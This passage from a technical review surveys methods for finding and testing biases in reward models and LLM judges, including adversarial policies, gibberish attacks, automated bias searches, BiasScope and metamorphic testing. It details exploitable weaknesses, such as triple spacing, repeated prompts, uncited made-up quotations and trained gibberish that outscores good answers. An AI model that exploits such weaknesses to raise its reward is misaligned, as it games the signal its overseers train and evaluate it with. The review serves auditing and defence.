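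REFORM also adds the failures it finds to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang select the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the model most. They generate misscored versions of both responses in each pair, add them to the dataset with the correct labels, and train a new reward model from scratch. This increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

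Retraining from scratch was important. On the PKU Beavertails safety dataset, the original reward model ranked 68.8% of ordinary test pairs correctly and the retrained one 67.0%. Continuing to train the original model on the new examples instead cut its accuracy to 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

In the version they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%, using models including Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. They tested four changes to a response: making it longer, capitalising its harmful words, repeating those words and misspelling them. A language model applied these changes to the preferred responses in the test set, and the researchers counted how many of the reward model's correct rankings became incorrect. Robustness to capitalisation got slightly worse.

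Each perturbation tests a property that someone wrote down, such as "padding a good response should not drop its score below that of a bad one". The test of the repair was therefore specification-driven, although the search for failures named no attributes. Three of the four perturbations also appear as labels on the paper's example failures, including "capitalization of harmful words" for the refusal about the cyberattack. So the test is good evidence about faults the researchers had already recognised, but a repaired model could pass it and still have other faults that the search would find. Running the search again on the repaired model would check for those faults more directly.

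### Training a policy to find failures

Bukharin and colleagues do rerun their search after each repair. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model solely to write responses that the target reward model overrates. Adv-RM learns from the scores of complete responses, so unlike REFORM, it does not have to score unfinished ones.

The second reward model, which serves as the oracle during the search, enters the training signal directly. Write $R_1$ for the target's score and $R_2$ for the second model's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversarial policy receives

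$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt and $C$ is a penalty large enough to make the second case always worse. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

With λ at 8, if the target scores a response at 1, above its threshold, the policy receives 1 − 4 = −3 when the second model scores that response at 0.5, and 1 + 16 = 17 when the second model scores it at −2. The policy quickly learns to write responses that the second model scores very low and the target still scores above average.

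The method needs both the threshold and the unequal weights. In the artificial setting with a third reward model as the standard, the full method succeeded in 93% of attempts. It never succeeded without the threshold, and it succeeded in only 16% of attempts with equal weights on the two models. With equal weights, the policy can find responses that both models score highly, but to different degrees.

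The researchers then attacked three of the best reward models on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the adversarial response to an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. They compared their attack with TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, and with a policy trained against the target in the usual way but for too long. The table gives success rates according to human annotators.

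| Target | TextFooler | Overtrained policy | Adv-RM | A weakness that Adv-RM exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt scores well |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text scores well |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | Text without punctuation scores well |

The overtrained policy was also trained to get high scores from the target, but it did poorly because its responses were often still good, apart from quirks such as too much formatting. Searching for high scores alone does not reliably find failures, since good responses get high scores too. Adv-RM did better because an oracle guided it throughout training instead of only sorting the results afterwards. However, it inherits the oracle's mistakes, including any that both reward models share.

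Each target model had a different weakness, and attacks seldom transferred between models. They transferred weakly in some cases involving the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Failures found in one reward model are therefore a poor test of another, so each model needs its own search.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial responses to its training data as rejected examples, retrained it from scratch and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. This is stronger evidence than passing a test on a fixed list, but it shows only that this particular search found nothing. The process used about 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

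### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM rarely strays far from readable text because a policy that starts as a chat model mostly writes readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit. A language model writes a response as usual, then a fixed scheme replaces each token with a different one, either by using a random shuffle of the vocabulary or by looking up the token numbers in a different model's vocabulary. This turns ordinary sentences into nonsense before the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write text that becomes high-scoring nonsense. The method needs only the target reward model's scores, not gradients or a second reward model.

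The researchers mainly targeted Skywork-V2-8B, the same model that gave higher scores to responses with triple spaces. They tested eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

| Response | Mean score | Share that beat the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answer | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Trained gibberish, second vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% |
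| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning response repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 13-point gap amounts to a prediction that people would almost certainly prefer the gibberish.

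The random tokens are the closest equivalent to the stray characters that Miller and colleagues fed to UNIX programs, and they exposed no failures in the first target. Against a second target, built on Qwen, they scored higher than GPT-5's answer only 1% of the time. There are many failures, but a search has to use the scores to find them. Before training, the shuffled responses had a mean score of −18.2, and about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

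Using gibberish also avoids most of the oracle problem, since everyone can agree that a string of code fragments is a worse story than GPT-5's. Someone still has to check the output, because the policy could in principle learn to write tokens that turn into sensible prose after the exchange. The method can find only one class of failure, nonsense that is scored highly, and finding it doesn't establish whether a policy in ordinary training would ever write such text.

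Other recent searches use only readable text and seek a better oracle than a second reward model. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model turns correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones that the reward model might still accept, and the actual correctness of each step determines the outcome. This avoids relying on a second reward model that may share the first one's errors, but it works only where correctness is well defined.

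*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) pairs a policy that seeks high scores with an auditor network that reads the reward model's internal activations. Moving from a rejected response to a preferred one tends to shift these activations in a consistent direction. The auditor flags a response as suspicious when it gets a high score by shifting them in some other direction. This could work on tasks without an answer key, but it may also flag responses that are good in ways absent from the training data.

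Some searches are restricted to make them more focused. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines topics, personas, goals and tactics from a list that people wrote, so its search is only partly hypothesis-free.

### What a pile of examples leaves out

Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds failures but not the reasons for them. If Nemotron 340B overrates an unpunctuated response, for example, that response probably also differs from an ordinary one in length, wording and tone, and the auditor can't tell from the score which difference matters. An obvious next step is to restore the punctuation, change nothing else and score the response again.

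Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their gibberish responses by cutting them short at various points. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the score to more than 30. Repeated fragments alone therefore cannot explain the high scores, and length plays some part, but this is far from enough to predict which other strings score well.

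The number of examples is also a poor guide to the number of faults, because all 800 responses from a single trained policy could exploit the same weakness. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse, and they suspect the examples were too similar.

Exhaustive search does better in this respect because it returns a score for every token. Christian and colleagues could use the full ranking to check whether common words score higher, which they could not have done with only a list of the worst failures. But they had to think of word frequency as an explanation themselves, and find a table of word frequencies to test it.

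Auditors need a general description of a fault before they can state it as a property, estimate how many ordinary responses it affects, or tell whether retraining removed it or only taught the model to reject the examples already found. Some searches, like the one that found triple spacing, are designed to produce such a description.

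## Searching for general biases without a list of suspects

Pathmanathan and Huang's search returns misscored responses, whereas Wang and colleagues' search returns general descriptions, such as "Triple spaces between words". These descriptions add a source of error, because a reward model may misscore a response for reasons other than the one described.

### How scored samples become candidate biases

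The search runs separately on each of 20 topics. A language model writes user prompts on the topic, and six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters write responses. The reward model then scores the responses.

Next, a language model reads several responses to the same prompt, along with their scores, and lists features that are more common among the low-scoring responses. The scores it sees are reversed, so responses that scored 9, 6 and 2 appear as 0, 3 and 7. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores so that the language model looks for flaws in the responses that the reward model scored highly, because with the true scores it might mostly list their virtues.

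Each topic starts with 64 candidate attributes. To test an attribute $A$, a language model builds counterfactual pairs by rewriting ordinary responses to include it. If $y$ is the original response to prompt $x$ and $y_A$ is the rewritten one, the search measures

$$R(A) = \text{mean of } \big[r(x, y_A) - r(x, y)\big]$$

$$J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_A$$

The search looks for attributes with a high $R$ and a low $J$, which the reward model scores highly and the judge scores poorly. Wang and colleagues measured an attribute's effect by rewriting responses. Comparing sampled responses with and without the attribute would have been simpler, but responses with a rare attribute are hard to sample. Rewriting let them test triple spacing, which ordinary responses almost never contain.

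The search then runs for five rounds. The first round cuts the 64 candidates to 16. In each later round, a language model is given the results of earlier versions and writes four variations on each remaining candidate, and the search selects from the old candidates and the new variations together. In total, it tests 320 attributes per topic and keeps at most ten.

Each round first discards some of the attributes that fail to raise the score or that the judge prefers. It then favours attributes on the Pareto frontier, where no other attribute has both a higher $R$ and a lower $J$. Suppose one attribute raises the score by 3.0 and wins 45% of the judge's comparisons, a second raises it by 1.2 and wins 2%, and a third raises it by 1.0 and wins 30%. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so it is discarded first, and the other two stay. This helps keep attributes like triple spacing,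 which the judge almost always rejects, alongside attributes that raise the score more.

After further filtering, 17 candidates from seven topics reached a final test on new prompts. Three language models rewrote the responses, and each candidate had one p-value per rewriter. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the attribute made no difference. Wang and colleagues took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by 17 and required a result below 0.01. For example, p-values of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.4 give 0.0001 × 2 × 17 = 0.0034, which passes.

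Using the middle value means two of the three rewriters must show the effect, so one bad rewriter can't create or hide a bias. Multiplying by 17 is a Bonferroni correction. Without it, 17 tests at the 0.01 level would have up to a 17% chance of at least one false positive. The search had tried far more than 17 attributes by then, but the correction only has to cover the final 17 because they were tested on new prompts.

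### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

Ten of the 17 candidates passed on both measures. The table shows three that passed and three that failed, with one figure for each rewriter.

| Attribute | Topic | Rise in score | Judge preferred it | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from a named official | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes |
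| Claim to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% | Yes |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
| A sentence on "what would change my view" | Political opinions | 3.08, 1.99, 1.71 | 43%, 59%, 33% | No |
| Long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |

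The quotations were often made up. When a user asked whether a newspaper had printed a correction, the model originally responded that it couldn't provide information about specific articles. The rewrite added that the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said "That's false."

The TikTok result shows why one rewriter isn't enough. With only the first rewriter, the preference for long bullets would have looked like the largest bias in the study, but the rise was less than one point with the other two. The first rewriter had probably changed something else as well.

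"Hope this helps!" failed for a different reason. The reward model very consistently scored responses higher with the phrase, but the judge showed no preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise of 0.93 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 72% that people prefer the response with the phrase, all else being equal. That is strangely high for a stock phrase, and a policy could learn to end every answer with it. The search misses this kind of filler because it only keeps attributes that the judge disfavors.

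To check the rewriting, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade how well each pair isolated its attribute, and between 95% and 99% of each rewriter's pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was also one of the three rewriters, so it was partly grading its own work. In another check, a language model guessed the attribute from the pairs alone, and 93% of its guesses had essentially the right meaning.

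Some of the printed examples still have an obvious confound. In one, the original response to a request for help sneaking into a concert is just "I can't fulfill that request." The rewrite adds a long sentence about mistakes that get people caught. The rewriter had instructions to keep the length about the same, which is hardly possible with a five-word refusal. Part of the measured preference may be for any response longer than a bare refusal. An auditor could check this by adding an unrelated sentence of the same length instead. Triple spacing doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't change the words.

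After finding a bias involving triple spaces on political questions, Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics. Triple spaces clearly raised the score on 11 topics, clearly lowered it on seven and had no clear effect on two. The largest rise was 2.37 points, for conspiracy theories, and the largest fall was 3.68 points, for workplace emails. With each topic weighted equally, the average effect was only 0.07 points, so someone who saw only the average would have concluded that spacing doesn't matter.

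Wang and colleagues limited the study to the Skywork-V2 family because calls to the judge were the main cost. *One Bias After Another* examines the same Skywork model but starts with named biases.

### Whether several rounds beat one

A language model that compares sampled responses can only propose attributes that appear in some of those responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that varying the candidates over several rounds may be important for finding rarer biases.

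The researchers tested the value of rounds by spending the same 320 attributes in three ways: five rounds with four variations each, three rounds with eight, and a single round. To compare the results, they sorted the surviving attributes from the largest $R$ to the smallest and computed

$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i} \langle e_i, e_j \rangle\Big)$$

where $e_i$ is a numerical representation of the attribute's description and the inner product $\langle e_i, e_j \rangle$ measures how similar two descriptions are. If the strongest attribute has an $R$ of 2.0 and the next has an $R$ of 1.5 with a similarity of 0.8, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. The formula therefore gives little credit for finding the same bias twice.

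Five rounds did best and a single round did worst, but the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced attributes that survived the filtering. The abstract of the ICML version keeps the February preprint's wording, that iteration "outperforms" a single large round. The abstract listed at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, more modestly claims that iteration "provides benefits", which better fits a single run per version.

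### Planting biases to see whether the search finds them

A list of ten biases doesn't show how many the search missed. Wang and colleagues planted biases of their own to estimate the search's recall, the share of existing biases that it finds. They chose three attributes that simple code can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists.

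In this test, the same reward model produced both the reward model's score and the judge's score. When a response had the planted attribute, the researchers added a fixed amount $b$ to the first score and subtracted $b$ from the second. They also added random noise to both scores, to represent everything else that affects them, and checked whether the language model proposed the planted attribute.

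Detection often succeeded even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. The attribute's frequency mattered more. Detection was best when a sizeable share of the sampled responses had the attribute and a sizeable share lacked it, and it worsened when the attribute was very rare or nearly universal. This makes sense because the language model can only compare responses that differ. If every response starts with "Sure", nothing in the samples shows that the reward model scores that opening higher.

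Each detection rate is based on only ten trials, so the rates are very uncertain. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The test also covered only the first step, in which the model proposes candidates. Later rounds of variation might recover some of the rare biases that this step misses. All three planted attributes are ones that most auditors would put on a list, so the test provides little evidence about recall for strange attributes.

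Wang and colleagues found nothing for 13 of the 20 topics. They conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, but that they haven't exhausted the search. The claim about obvious biases holds only if the relevant attribute varies among the sampled responses and the judge doesn't share the bias.

### BiasScope: learning from a judge's mistakes

The methods so far start from scores, but an LLM judge can also explain its verdicts. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, use these explanations to look for biases. BiasScope starts with a library of seven known biases, concerning length, position, appeals to authority, famous model names, faulty reasoning behind a correct conclusion, positive or negative tone, and labels such as "polished by experts". It then repeats the following steps up to four times:

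1. For each pair of responses in RewardBench, a larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the rejected response to show a bias drawn at random from the library.
2. The judge being audited compares the rewritten response with the preferred one and explains its choice.
3. When the judge chooses wrongly, the researchers prompt it to elaborate on its reasoning, in the hope of exposing more errors.
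4. The teacher reads the explanations, names the biases it finds in them and merges duplicates.
5. For each new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to show it. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias joins the library.

JudgeBench contains 620 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is objectively correct, so the test doesn't depend on another judge's preferences.

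Lai and colleagues audited seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They validated the fewest biases for Qwen3-8B, with 14, and the most for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 48. On average, the validated biases raised a judge's error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points. The error rate rose most in mathematics, by 11.1 points, where the judges had originally made the fewest errors.

The 6.9-point average is probably too high because Lai and colleagues calculated it on the same 620 pairs they had used to decide which biases to keep. That selection favored biases that happened to do well on those pairs. Measuring the selected biases on new pairs, as Wang and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

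The number of biases found also depends on the auditor's resources. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search validated 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and nine with GPT-OSS-20B. In a separate one-round experiment, using the full dataset of about 9,000 samples instead of a quarter of it raised the count for the same judge from 11 to 21. So 14 validated biases for one judge and 48 for another do not mean that the second has more than three times as many.

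### When any rise in error counts

BiasScope accepts a bias if the error rate rises by any amount. Suppose a rewrite doesn't bias the judge but still flips 62 of its 620 verdicts, each with an equal chance of going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The number of errors will then rise about 45% of the time, fall about 45% of the time and otherwise stay the same. BiasScope would therefore accept around nine out of 20 such candidates.

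A stricter rule could require a rise that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. With 62 flips, that means at least 14 extra errors, or 2.3 percentage points. Lai and colleagues publish full results for Qwen3-8B, and 12 of its 14 biases meet this standard, with rises of 3.8 points or more. Chance is a good explanation for the other two, "stereotype bias" (0.8 points) and "moral licensing" (0.4 points).

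The error rate on the unmodified benchmark varied slightly between rounds, at 36.7%, 36.6%, 37.1% and 37.1%. Moral licensing, with an error rate of 37.1%, passed because the researchers compared it with the first figure. It would have failed against either of the last two.

Chance is a bigger worry for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge with 48 validated biases. It was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, which is close to guessing, and the verdicts of a judge that is guessing flip easily. If 40% of its verdicts flipped at random, the stricter rule would require a rise of about 4.5 points, and Lai and colleagues report an average rise of 4.5 points for this judge. Its list includes both a "complexity bias" and a "simplification bias", which favour complicated and simple explanations respectively. The judge might have each preference on different questions, but a rule that passes almost half of all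 harmless candidates would also produce lists like this.

A rewrite can also raise the error rate without showing the named bias if it accidentally corrects the wrong answer. In a check of three biases, the share of "wrong" answers that matched the correct one rose from 6.6% before rewriting to 8.5% afterwards. This 1.9-point increase is too small to explain a seven-point rise in the error rate, but it could explain a rise of less than one point.

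Rewriting may also make the answer longer. On RewardBench, the rewrites raised the error rates of two judges by an average of about 21 points, but by only 2.2 points after the researchers cut the rewritten responses to roughly their original length. Lai and colleagues take the remaining 2.2 points as evidence that length isn't the key factor. Their best argument is that when they rewrote responses only to make them longer, then cut them in the same way, the error rate fell 2.5 points below the original. Cutting a response does harm it, so the 2.2 points may understate the effect of the other biases. Still, cutting removed about nine-tenths of the rise, and length could account for much of it. A useful control would be to have the teacher rewrite the wrong answers without targeting any bias, which would show how much of the effect comes simply from rewriting by a larger model.

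Some of the names also overlap. Qwen3-8B's 14 biases include both "educational bias" and "educational value bias", and both "action bias" and "actionable information bias". One of the 14, length bias, was in the library from the start, so it wasn't a discovery.

### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. The teacher wrote ten biased versions of the wrong answer in each of the 620 pairs, making 6,200 new pairs. The researchers kept the 1,341 pairs on which another model, Qwen3-32B, chose the wrong answer in both orders. Human annotators then found the two answers equivalent in 163 of these, and removing those left 1,178.

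| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Error rose by 25.9 points on average, and three of the five judges did worse than guessing. The ten biases came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, by far the smallest model involved, so a low-compute search on a small judge can produce test cases that mislead much larger judges. By contrast, Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models rarely transferred.

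But we can't attribute the whole rise to the biases, because keeping only pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong also selected questions that are difficult for language models in general. Testing the five judges on the original versions of the same pairs would separate the two effects. The error rates also come from cases chosen to be hard, so they are a poor estimate of how often these judges fail in ordinary use.

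### Does a starting list make the search specification-driven?

BiasScope starts with seven biases, which resemble a list of suspects. They influence which mistakes the judge makes, and therefore which explanations the teacher reads. If these starting biases determined the results, BiasScope would be closer to a specification-driven audit.

Lai and colleagues tested this by replacing the seeds with five social biases (gender stereotypes, racial stereotypes, pronouns, culture and names). They ran one round on each of three judges. The search found length bias and confirmation bias in all three, along with preferences for complex or detailed answers. Length was no longer a seed, so the search had found it from the judges' behaviour. Almost none of the biases it found were social.

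This is good evidence that the seeds mainly provoke errors and that BiasScope belongs with hypothesis-free methods. Although a person chose the seeds, the attribute BiasScope finally tests comes from the judge's mistakes.

Lai and colleagues also suggest that the judges are largely unaffected by social biases. The experiment supports this only weakly, because JudgeBench measures correctness in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a person's name or pronoun is rarely relevant to the answer. A judge could pass this test and still treat groups unfairly when comparing job references, for example.

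### Explanations, executable patterns and preference data

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another. The model first imitates explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each pair, and a rewriter tests each one by editing the responses. Adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Further training favours explanations that pass both tests.

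Testing in both directions is stricter than Wang and colleagues' method, which only adds the attribute. With one reward model as the target, 48% of the best trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% from an older method that chooses from prewritten attributes. Explanations that start from the responses therefore seem to fit better than those from a fixed list, though more than half still fail. Passing shows only that the reward model responds to the behaviour, which may well deserve a higher score, so separating biases from legitimate preferences takes another step.

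*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for misleading patterns in the data used to train text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as code instead of a description. The code is a true-or-false expression, such as whether the text contains the word "never", so a computer can check every example in exactly the same way, without a rewriter or judge.

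The method splits the data in two. On the first part, it tests whether each pattern is associated with a label and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the patterns it accepts. A pattern must then pass again on the second part. Either the correction or the second test would have made BiasScope's list more reliable. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears.

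A model may not use a pattern that appears in the data, so the method also edits the pattern out of examples and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns validated in MNLI, the classifier BERT relied on nine and the similar RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the method found no patterns that the model exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the data stages to RewardBench 2, so their results don't show whether any reward model uses the patterns they found. Code can detect some biases easily, such as triple spaces, but detecting an invented quotation requires knowing what the person said.

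*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also studies preference data instead of a trained reward model. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break numerical representations into parts that people can interpret. Wang and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the reward model itself and had less success than with their main method. By studying the data, a developer can catch an unwanted preference before any training. But a reward model may not learn every preference in its data, and it can acquire others elsewhere. The follow-up to the token search found that reward models trained on identical data kept the leanings of their base models.

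None of the four methods in the table below starts with the attribute it reports. They differ in where the attribute comes from and how much evidence they require before accepting it.

| Method | What people fix beforehand | Source of the attribute | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 topics, and the judge | Scored responses, then variations | The reward model favours it and the judge doesn't, on new prompts and with two of three rewriters |
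| Lai and colleagues | Seven seed biases, and two benchmarks with labels | The judge's explanations of its errors | Any rise in error on JudgeBench |
| *RewardExplainer* | Preference datasets, and GPT-4o's example explanations | Pairs that the reward model has ranked | The score rises when a rewriter adds it and falls when a rewriter removes it |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | A labelled dataset, and a restriction to surface patterns | Unlabelled examples | A corrected association with a label, repeated on held-out data; for classifiers, also a changed prediction after an edit |

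## Testing properties that people have written down

A specification-driven audit starts with a property that someone wants the reward model to have, such as not giving points for filler. To test for it, an auditor has to choose an edit that adds filler, choose the responses to edit, specify how the edit should affect the score, and decide how much deviation to tolerate. Any of these choices can be wrong, so a test sometimes fails because it was badly designed, even though the reward model has the property.

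### Three types of test

The usual names for such tests come from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test edits the input in a way that should leave the output unchanged. A directional expectation test edits the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The table gives an example of each from a 2019 test of Google's commercial sentiment analysis, with an equivalent for a reward model.

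| Type | CheckList's example | Failures | For a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76% | For "What is 7 × 8?", "56" must outscore "54" |
| Invariance | Changing a place name in a tweet doesn't change its sentiment | 21% | Tripling the spaces between words must not change the score |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make a tweet more positive | 35% | Replacing a correct date with a wrong one must lower the score |

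Only the minimum functionality test needs a known answer. The other two can use any stored text, so they are easy to run in large numbers.

CheckList also gives testers a grid to fill in, with abilities such as handling negation or names on one side and the three types of test on the other. A written list covers only what people think of, and an empty cell in the grid can prompt them to think of more. In one user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

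In QuickCheck, one counterexample refutes a property. By that standard every reward model would fail nearly every invariance test, because almost any edit shifts the score slightly. Testers therefore allow some tolerance. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues counted the "You are lame" test as failed only if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1.

### Metamorphic relations for a judge

Invariance and directional tests both check metamorphic relations. If $f$ is the program and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are two or more inputs, a metamorphic relation has the form

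$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a program that computes sines. Few people know whether −0.5365 is right for sin(12), but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a tester can run the program on π − 12 and compare the results. The output relation can also be an inequality. Adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results, and in the survey's example the number falls from about 4.2 million for "metamorphic" to 8,380 for "metamorphic testing".

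Zheng, Zhou and colleagues stress in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness. Breaking it indicates a fault, but satisfying it doesn't show that either output is correct, since a search engine that returned no results for any query would still pass the keyword test.

For an LLM judge, let $J(x, y, z)$ be 1 if the judge prefers the first response $y$ to prompt $x$, 0 if it prefers the second response $z$, and ½ for a tie. Let $s(y)$ be $y$ with extra spaces, and $e(y)$ be $y$ with a factual error inserted. Three useful relations are

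$$\text{Swapped order:} \quad J(x, z, y) = 1 - J(x, y, z)$$

$$\text{Extra spaces:} \quad J(x, s(y), z) = J(x, y, z)$$

$$\text{Factual error:} \quad J(x, y, e(y)) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ J(x, e(y), y) = 0$$

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) includes an example of the first. The prompt is a request for two rhymes for "Moon", and the answer "Soon, Loon" appears as Response A in one run and Response B in the other. A judge that picks Response A both times has chosen "Soon, Loon" in one run and rejected it in the other.

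Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, give an example of a spacing failure, though GPT-4o was answering a question, not acting as a judge. A passage said that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but it answered "cirque" when random extra spaces were added and nothing else changed. The researchers consider "unknown" correct because, they say, cirques form glaciers, not the other way round. Geologists would disagree, since glaciers carve cirques. The test reveals a failure whichever answer is correct, because extra spaces shouldn't change the answer.

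The factual-error relation applies only when the prompt asks for facts and the original response is right about the detail that changes. Changing 1969 to 1971 in an answer about when people first landed on the Moon qualifies, but changing a date in a fairy tale doesn't. This relation catches a judge that calls every pair a tie, which the other two relations would miss.

A published list included spacing well before Wang and colleagues found triple spaces in their search. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* collected relations from papers published up to June 2024, including one that adding spaces should make no difference. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also includes clusters of extra spaces among its tests for LLM judges. So a written list can contain odd items, especially if testers borrow from one another.

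### One audit with numbers

A written property can require that ending a response with a stock phrase, such as "I hope this helps!", add almost nothing to a reward model's score. Wang and colleagues' search was less strict. It discarded a similar phrase, even though the phrase raised the score, because their judge had no preference either way.

Before scoring any responses, the developer writes down three things:

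- The property: adding the phrase raises the score by no more than 0.2 points on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 points means a 55% predicted preference for the version with the phrase.
- The sample: one response to each of 200 prompts, drawn at random from the kind of prompts the reward model will be used on.
- The decision rule: the reward model fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average rise is above 0.2 and passes if the whole interval is below 0.2. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

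The 200 counterfactual pairs consist of each response $y_i$ and the same response with the phrase added, $y_i'$. For each pair, the developer computes the difference

$$d_i = r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i)$$

Suppose the differences have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The confidence interval is then

$$0.35 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.35 \pm 0.11$$

or 0.24 to 0.46. The whole interval is above 0.2, so the reward model fails. With only 50 pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would be 0.13 to 0.57 and the result would be inconclusive.

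Pairing makes the test much more precise, because adding a phrase changes scores far less than changing the prompt does. If scores had a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts, comparing 200 responses with the phrase to 200 unrelated responses without it would give a margin of error of about ±1 point.

The developer has to choose the decision rule before seeing the result, because one who had already seen the 0.35 and wanted to release the model might decide that a rise of 0.5 was tolerable.

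An average can also hide large effects that cancel out, as happened with triple spaces across Wang and colleagues' 20 topics. An audit that applied the 0.2-point rule to an even mix of those topics would probably not have failed Skywork-V2-8B. Someone who suspects a bias depends on topic should write a separate property for each topic and correct for the larger number of tests.

### Edits that change too much

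Auditors can add a fixed phrase to a response without changing anything else, but for most attributes they use a language model to rewrite the response, and it often changes other things too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example pair for testing whether a reward model favours length. The short response says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one should only add words, but it also names jogging and cycling and mentions 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A higher score for the long response could therefore reflect a preference for length, detail or technical language.

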